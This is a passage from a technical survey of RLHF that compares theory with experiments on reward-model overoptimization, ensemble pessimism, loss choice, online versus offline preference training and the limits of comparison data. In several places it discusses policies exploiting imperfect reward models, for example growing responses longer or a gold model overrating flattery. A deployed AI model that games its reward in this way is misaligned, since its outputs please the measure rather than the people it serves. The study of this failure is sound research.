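To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies from the Qwen3 family with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data had 300 comparisons per prompt, and they added prompts to increase the total from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward across all amounts of optimization, measured on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses to each. They optimized by best-of-n or *exponential tilting*, which reweights the sampled responses to approximate the exact KL-penalized optimum. The table gives the share of variation ($R^2$) that each formula explains in four of the ten settings.

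| Proxy parameters | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula and reversed 33.6% of the exact ones. The trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit.

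The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker. With exact labels, paired tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies. They do not distinguish the two formulas for the smallest proxy, with or without noise, or for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels under tilting. The choice matters little to a developer planning a dataset. Going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons under $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 37% under $\log M$.

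Aouad and colleagues also recommend setting the KL budget to about $\log(pM)$, which is at most 12 nats for 100,000 comparisons. This advice suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, which needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, pooling comparisons helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats, although the pool never held more than 4,000 comparisons.

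### The one-over-root-n rate

Under the standard guarantee, the error in the reward weights shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a fixed set of weights determines every reward, the policy's gain should approach a ceiling roughly as $a - b/\sqrt{M}$, whereas the $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted by Aouad and colleagues grows without limit. The predictions differ because Aouad and colleagues give each response an unrelated reward, while under a linear reward, comparisons of some responses help determine the rewards of others.

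The experiment did not fit a curve with a ceiling. If the measured gains lay exactly on the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line, $a - b/\sqrt{M}$ would explain only about 89% of the variation, so it would probably have fitted worse than the line. A curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly, such as $a - bM^{-0.1}$, would explain more than 99%. The results therefore count against the classical rate but do not show that gains continue forever.

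Zhu and colleagues tested the rate only on simulated data. As predicted, the weighted error of the MLE in their four-response example fell as the sample grew from 10 to 500, while the greedy policy remained poor. Nobody can measure this error on a language model trained on human choices, because there are no known true weights to compare with.

Accuracy on new pairs is an indirect substitute. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues on frozen and trained reward models, the trained model gained 2.7 points between 8,000 and 40,000 comparisons and 3.3 points between 40,000 and 400,000. If its gap to the best possible accuracy had shrunk as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the second gain would have been only about 1.5 points. Three dataset sizes are too few to establish a rate. But the frozen model levelled off early, so the results suggest that training the features either slows the approach to a ceiling or raises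 the ceiling.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size barely did better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and that all of them improved beyond that threshold. The linear theory predicts that data requirements grow with the number of features, but the threshold hardly changed with model size. Other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this result, so it may be specific to the setup. Training for four passes instead of one did not change the gold reward, whereas four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so the limit was evidently information rather than training time.

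### Pessimism tested with ensembles

The pessimism theorem predicts that a policy will do better if it discounts uncertain rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In half of the tests, they reversed 25% of the labels.

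With best-of-n sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, there was no overoptimization when responses were scored by the minimum across a reward-model ensemble or with a variance penalty, whether or not the labels were noisy. Using the ensemble mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with noisy ones.

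In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. Without pessimism, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimization, and it noticeably lowered the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Both results suggest that the KL penalty is a poor substitute for a measure of uncertainty in the reward.

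These experiments support the idea of pessimism more than the theorem, because the theorem's confidence set measures error from having a finite number of labels, while the ensemble measures variation from random initialization and data order. That variation would vanish under the theorem's premises.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, obtained less favourable results with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time, both on summaries and in helpfulness dialogues.

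Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. They still failed when all members made the same mistake. For example, policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

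Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than the other ways of combining scores. Computing the minimum takes some care because preference comparisons don't determine a reward model's average reward for each prompt. One of five scores may therefore be lowest only because its model has the lowest baseline. The team added a term to the training loss to keep the baselines close together.

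Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If an adversary may shift the distribution of plausible rewards but pays a KL cost of weight $\beta$, the worst case is

$$\tilde r(x, y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r(x, y)/\beta}\big].$$

The formula gives the mean of the plausible rewards when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when $\beta$ is small. If the rewards are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, and Hahami and colleagues recommend this version as a default for small ensembles. The default can be far too severe. If four models score a response 2 and a fifth scores it −1, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the exact formula gives −0.84, but the Gaussian version gives −7.6, well below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report no new experiments.

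Later work has mostly reduced the compute that pessimism requires. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output heads and achieved about the same gold reward as three separate models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the reward of responses that look unlike the training data.

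New theory often keeps the old assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its regularization is equivalent to pessimism, but only when the reward is a linear function of a fixed encoder's output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the loss of a pessimistic best-of-n policy falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, using a confidence bound that is valid only for large samples.

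The qualitative prediction holds up well for errors on which reward models disagree. Pessimism cannot detect an error that the models share, and the theory does not predict that it can.

### Squared loss against logistic loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses methods such as DPO that learn from a fixed dataset. It proves that, for small $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one is at most of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon/c}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the learned policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum, $C$ is a coverage constant, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss around the optimum. The logistic loss that DPO uses flattens as the gap between two responses grows, so its $c$ can be tiny. The theorem therefore favours the squared loss used in IPO, which has the same curvature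 everywhere.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter T5 policy and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. Under logistic loss, the policy improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under squared loss, it improved at a similar rate and did not collapse. By the end of training, the measured curvature was 0.00066 for logistic loss and 2.0 for squared loss. If coverage and excess loss are equal, the bound for logistic loss is therefore about 55 times the bound for squared loss.

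The result went in the predicted direction, but the explanation is less certain. Logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at the start of training. The curvature becomes tiny only after the gaps between responses have grown very large, so its tiny final value is partly a consequence of the runaway training it is supposed to explain. Squared loss also gives each gap a finite target, which would prevent runaway training whatever the curvature. Every run used the same dataset, so the experiment tested the choice of loss and not the role of coverage.

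Squared loss performed better here because it was more stable, even though, as Agarwal and colleagues note, it corresponds to the less realistic model of how people choose. It implies that the probability of preferring a response rises linearly with the reward gap, which cannot be right for large gaps.

### Full rankings against pairs

Zhu and colleagues found that, for large samples under the Plackett–Luce model, whole rankings give a more precise estimate than the same rankings split into pairs. Their simulations with three features matched this result, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

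The full likelihood has only a modest advantage, at least when the responses are about equally good. In that case, one can calculate the information in each estimate exactly. Using the full likelihood is equivalent to having about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, and the gain is never more than a third, however long the rankings are.

Language-model practice provides no clear test. The improvement OpenAI reported for InstructGPT came from how it batched the pairs, not from a different likelihood.

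Pairs can also be preferable because the full likelihood, though more efficient in theory, relies on independence from irrelevant alternatives. In the earlier example, 30% of people prefer one concise answer to three similar detailed ones. A reward fitted to full rankings predicts that the concise answer would win only 20% of direct comparisons, while a reward fitted to pairs predicts the correct 30%.

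### What the successful proofs leave out

The two bounds on reward gains held up because their proofs rely little on the seven premises. The square-root bound in $K$ applies to every policy, however it was trained, and needs only a limit on the upper tail of the true reward. Aouad and colleagues found that the distribution of gold rewards was not Gaussian on any of the four prompts they checked. All four distributions were skewed towards low rewards, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. This departure is probably harmless, since a heavy lower tail does not help a policy gain reward.

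The bound in $M$ limits what any learner could infer from the labels, so it does not assume Bradley–Terry or exact optimization. It does assume that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it does not cover later rounds of data collection. It also assumes that rewards are unrelated, which is plainly false for paraphrases of the same answer. The good fit in $M$ is therefore more surprising and less well explained than the fit in $K$.

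Predictions about recovering the true weights, or about the most efficient way to estimate them, hold only if true weights exist. The general bounds are more robust, but they guarantee very little. For example, a policy whose true reward collapses during training still satisfies the square-root bound at every step.

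## Experiments that compare the failures

Finding out which false premise makes the true reward collapse requires changing one part of the pipeline while keeping the rest the same. Nobody has done this for all seven premises with human labellers, but several studies isolate one or two of them.

### What gold-reward experiments rule out

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in their experiments even though a single scalar reward model supplied error-free labels. Overoptimization therefore does not require dependent annotators or preferences that no single reward can describe. The assumptions whose failure could still explain it are coverage, fixed features, exact optimization and realizability. Realizability is included because the learned reward models were smaller than the gold model.

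Error-free labels do not follow the logistic formula, but this probably distorts the results little. Aouad and colleagues found similar trends with exact and logistic labels when they used the same starting weights, order of pairs and test responses for both. Their comparison covers the peak gold reward but not the later fall.

This inference is limited because the experiments define the gold reward as the target, so they cannot measure harm from labels that misrepresent what people want. If the gold model overrates flattery, a more flattering policy counts as better. Biased human labels could therefore do more damage than overoptimization without changing any gold-reward curve. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

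### Why online training beats offline training

Other experiments test two ways of training on the same preference comparisons. Offline training fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Online training first fits a reward or preference model to them, then uses that model to label new responses from the policy. Neither method collects further human labels.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline methods on four datasets. Their gold model was an 11-billion-parameter pairwise preference model, so its labels need not come from one scalar reward. The policies and the learned preference models had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the IPO loss and differed only in the source of the responses.

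As the KL divergence grew, the win rate under both methods rose and then fell. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned only the offline runs extensively. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Explanation for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
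| The offline responses are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Slight gain over the starting policy; far worse than the policy that wrote the pairs |
| Offline policies are less accurate at classifying pairs | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Preference models are more accurate, but a policy's accuracy hardly predicts its win rate |
| The loss contrasts winners with losers | Train only on the winning responses | The gap remains on two of three datasets |
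| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but full shuffling removed most of the advantage. Order would not matter under exact optimization, so this is evidence that inexact optimization matters. Gradient training seems to make better use of pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs.

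The test shows that a wide variety of responses is not enough, but it does not fully rule out poor coverage as a cause. In another comparison, offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy than when both came from later, better policies. A dataset without the starting policy's typical responses does not cover the region where training begins. With the loss that trains only on winning responses, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage explains more of the gap in that case.

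Classifying responses and generating them can be very different skills. The preference models classified 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while the offline policies reached about 70% at best. The online policies scored slightly below 50% on these pairs but wrote better responses than the offline policies. No policy ranked its own responses significantly better than chance.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

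Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, begin with a proof that the gap should not exist under ideal conditions. Suppose that the reward class consists of the functions $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ in the policy class, and that an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$ replaces the KL penalty. Maximum likelihood then selects some reward $\log \hat\pi$. Training a policy on this reward maximizes

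$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)] + H(\pi) = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

and the maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy that offline training finds directly. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage. With a KL penalty, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the exact solutions.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for online and offline training. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the two with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. Online training won clearly more often than offline training, and it could also improve a policy already trained offline on the same comparisons.

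They considered several explanations:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels them, so they contain no new information about people's preferences.
- Offline methods might fail to stay near the reference policy, as Song and colleagues argue. Swamy and colleagues accept this as a contributing factor, but the gap remained when both methods used the same regularizer.
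- Extra samples might make optimization easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from the starting policy, online training still improved the offline policy.
- Reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

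The test with comparisons from the starting policy also gives some support to Tang's account. In that test, online training from the starting policy did only about as well as offline training, as one would expect if a mismatch between the data and the policy causes much of the gap.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the *generation–verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks a rule for judging answers is simpler than a policy for producing them. Offline training searches all policies, but online training has to search only those that are optimal for simple reward functions, if training finds such functions from fewer comparisons.

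This hypothesis predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. When Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In a second test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary, and online training gave no improvement. Another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

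Both results fit the prediction, but neither isolates the cause. Shortening the summaries also greatly reduces the number of possible responses, which makes coverage easier. A reward model would need the reference summary to predict ROUGE-L, but that summary is not part of its input. If it cannot predict the score, any theory in which online training relies on an accurate reward model predicts no improvement.

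The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons. In the experiments, the gap stayed at about 10–12 points as the researchers varied the amount of data. They suggest that the dataset was still too small for a policy to learn the task fully.

Razin and colleagues present evidence against a simple version of this explanation, in which DPO's implied reward is less accurate because the model must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Finding such a route is widely believed to be much harder than checking one. The implied reward was 99.3% accurate on test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, even though the policy generated no correct cycles.

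Their theorem explains how this is possible. A policy's implied reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin $\delta$ even if the probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the new policy will still almost never produce one. A good policy may still be harder to learn than a good judge, but the result shows that this difficulty need not make the implied reward a worse judge. The lower accuracy that Swamy and colleagues observed may therefore have another cause, such as the reliance on particular tokens that Razin and colleagues identify.

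The generation–verification gap also varies between tasks and stages of training. In controlled experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites work in which models were better at generating than at verifying.

### Where the two explanations part

Tang et al. and Swamy et al. agree that online training does better than offline training with the same comparisons and the same loss, and that a dedicated judge ranks pairs better than a policy does. They explain online training's advantage differently: Tang et al. attribute it to sampling from the current policy, and Swamy et al. to the relative simplicity of the reward. Fresh samples add no information, but an optimizer that takes a limited number of steps may still learn more from the same information in a different form.

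A simpler reward cannot explain the shuffling result, because the ordered and shuffled pairs had the same labels from the same preference model. Sampling from the current policy is not sufficient on its own, since it gave no benefit in the ROUGE-L test. The two explanations are compatible, because online training may need both a judge that is accurate on new responses and responses close to what the policy currently writes.

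In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often training refreshes the responses. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used an automatic checker to label mathematics answers and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score chat responses. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

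| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Using fresh responses made a much larger difference than choosing between DPO and GRPO. On mathematics, refreshing the responses only every 100 steps still gave 58.9%, so they did not have to be perfectly fresh. The chat runs all used the same ready-made reward model, so its simplicity cannot explain the 30-point difference between offline and online DPO. Some of the gain on chat may come from exploiting that reward model, since responses grew longer during training. AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for every other pattern that such exploitation can produce.

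Responses sampled from the model being trained are not always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained the chat model Zephyr on higher-quality responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These raised Zephyr's score by 8.6 points after it had received some preference training, but more diverse data worked better at the start. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compared offline and on-policy training for a system that interprets search queries. On-policy training made search rankings worse when several rewards were combined, while with a single reward the two methods' ranking scores were nearly identical (47.4 and 47.3).

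### The price of data, algorithm and reward-model size

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that InstructGPT used.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
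| Preference dataset: worst to best of 14, all with DPO | 51.5 → 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO with the same comparisons | +0.7 on average over five datasets |
| Reward model: 13 to 70 billion parameters, with PPO | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| More mathematics and code prompts, with the larger reward model | 62.8 → 62.4 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that data quality matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This order partly reflects how widely they varied each part. They tried only two algorithms but 14 datasets, some of which lowered the model's score below the 56.8 it had before preference training. In a narrower comparison, changing the data helped as much as changing the algorithm. UltraFeedback has both an overall rating for each response and ratings of separate aspects. Choosing winners by the average of the aspect ratings instead of the overall rating raised the score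 from 60.3 to 61.0, the same 0.7 points as the average gain from PPO.

The dataset comparison can detect harm that gold-reward experiments cannot. Training on 2024 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers rate anonymous models, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The prompts and responses also differ from those in other datasets, so the labels may not be the only cause. The safety score also depended on the algorithm. With the 2023 Arena data, it was 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO.

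Reward-model size mattered much more for selecting answers than for training a policy. With best-of-16 sampling, the gain over the untrained policy was 5.8 points with the smaller reward model and 10.3 with the larger one. After PPO, most of the larger model's benefit was on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The best-of-16 result differs from the summarization experiments of Swamy and colleagues, in which much smaller reward models did about as well as larger ones. Summaries may be easier to judge than answers to the wider range of tasks tested here.

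Greater accuracy on test pairs did not guarantee a better policy either. Training the smaller reward model on more datasets raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how each training pair affects validation performance and found that some pairs help one model and harm another. A ranking of datasets for Tülu 2 may therefore not hold for other models. The comparison of DPO with PPO changed both the loss and the freshness of the responses, and the results of Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that freshness matters more.

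### Comparisons on reasoning tasks

Even fresh and unlimited comparisons may lack information that training needs. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat a pretrained model as a collection of $m$ strategies, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for which question. They assume that there are far more questions than the model can tell apart. They prove that, for any such model and any method that learns only from noiseless comparisons, there is a measure of usefulness on which the result is worse than the best attainable by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$, even if the annotators all agree.

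A comparison does not record how much better the winner is. Suppose a direct strategy scores 1 on two questions and 0 on a third, while a cautious one scores 0.9 on all three. The cautious strategy has the higher total, 2.7 against 2, so a model that cannot tell the questions apart should always use it. The comparisons still favour the direct strategy, which wins two of the three.

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model checks and revises its own reasoning, is a cautious strategy of this kind. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they compared two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used as the annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs, whether it was given InstructGPT's labelling instructions or a one-line prompt.

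The test used no human annotators and left out the cases in which backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong. Including them might not reverse the result. Suppose backtracking raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the two strategies' errors are independent, and annotators always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. If annotators also always prefer the direct answer when both are correct, and choose at random when both are wrong, backtracking wins only 27% of comparisons.

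Label noise can supply the missing information if choices follow the logistic formula. Zhao and colleagues doubt that annotators' noise is that informative on reasoning tasks. They also prove that if the odds of winning instead equal the ratio of two utilities, the limit remains, with a factor of order $m$.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only comparisons can always select the best model, because comparisons do not show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a decline on another. The paper also tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training, and the loss on some of them rose throughout.

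A few numerical scores could recover much of this loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of scores proportional only to $(\log m)^2$. The scores would have to measure real usefulness, which is hard to guarantee when people supply them. Developers can use automatic checkers instead for mathematics and code, so the argument matters most for tasks that lack them, such as open-ended research.

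### Evidence on each premise

The table lists the best evidence of the harm caused by each false assumption. The experiments use different measures, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

| Premise | Best evidence of its cost | Known repair | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | After training on UltraFeedback, DPO reached 27.1% on MMLU-Pro and AuxDPO 39.3% | A separate reward model, or AuxDPO | Low: AuxDPO may also absorb mislabelled pairs |
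| Fixed features | Best-of-n reached a gold score of 0.5 with an ordinary reward model and 1.5 with one that preserved its features | Regularize the hidden states; refit the last layer on separate data | Moderate: a controlled test, but the repair also trains on preferred responses |
| Independent labels | Nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes | More annotators, and a second pool from another source | High that errors are correlated; low on the harm to policies |
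| Bradley–Terry | An AI annotator usually preferred correct answers without backtracking, as Zhao and colleagues found | Numerical scores, or models of pairwise preference | High that the formula is false for mixed populations; low on the cost in practice |
| Known coverage | Gold reward falls under strong optimization even with error-free labels | Fresh responses, pessimism and a KL penalty on sampled responses | High that the fall occurs; moderate that coverage is the main cause |
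| Exact optimization | Shuffling an online run's pairs removed most of their benefit on three of four datasets, as Tang and colleagues found | Refresh responses during training; remove pairs of near-identical responses | Moderate: a clean test, but with small models and one main loss |
| Single round | Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive by the fourth | Collect new comparisons, keep the old ones and restart the policy | Moderate: no run collected the same number of labels in one round |
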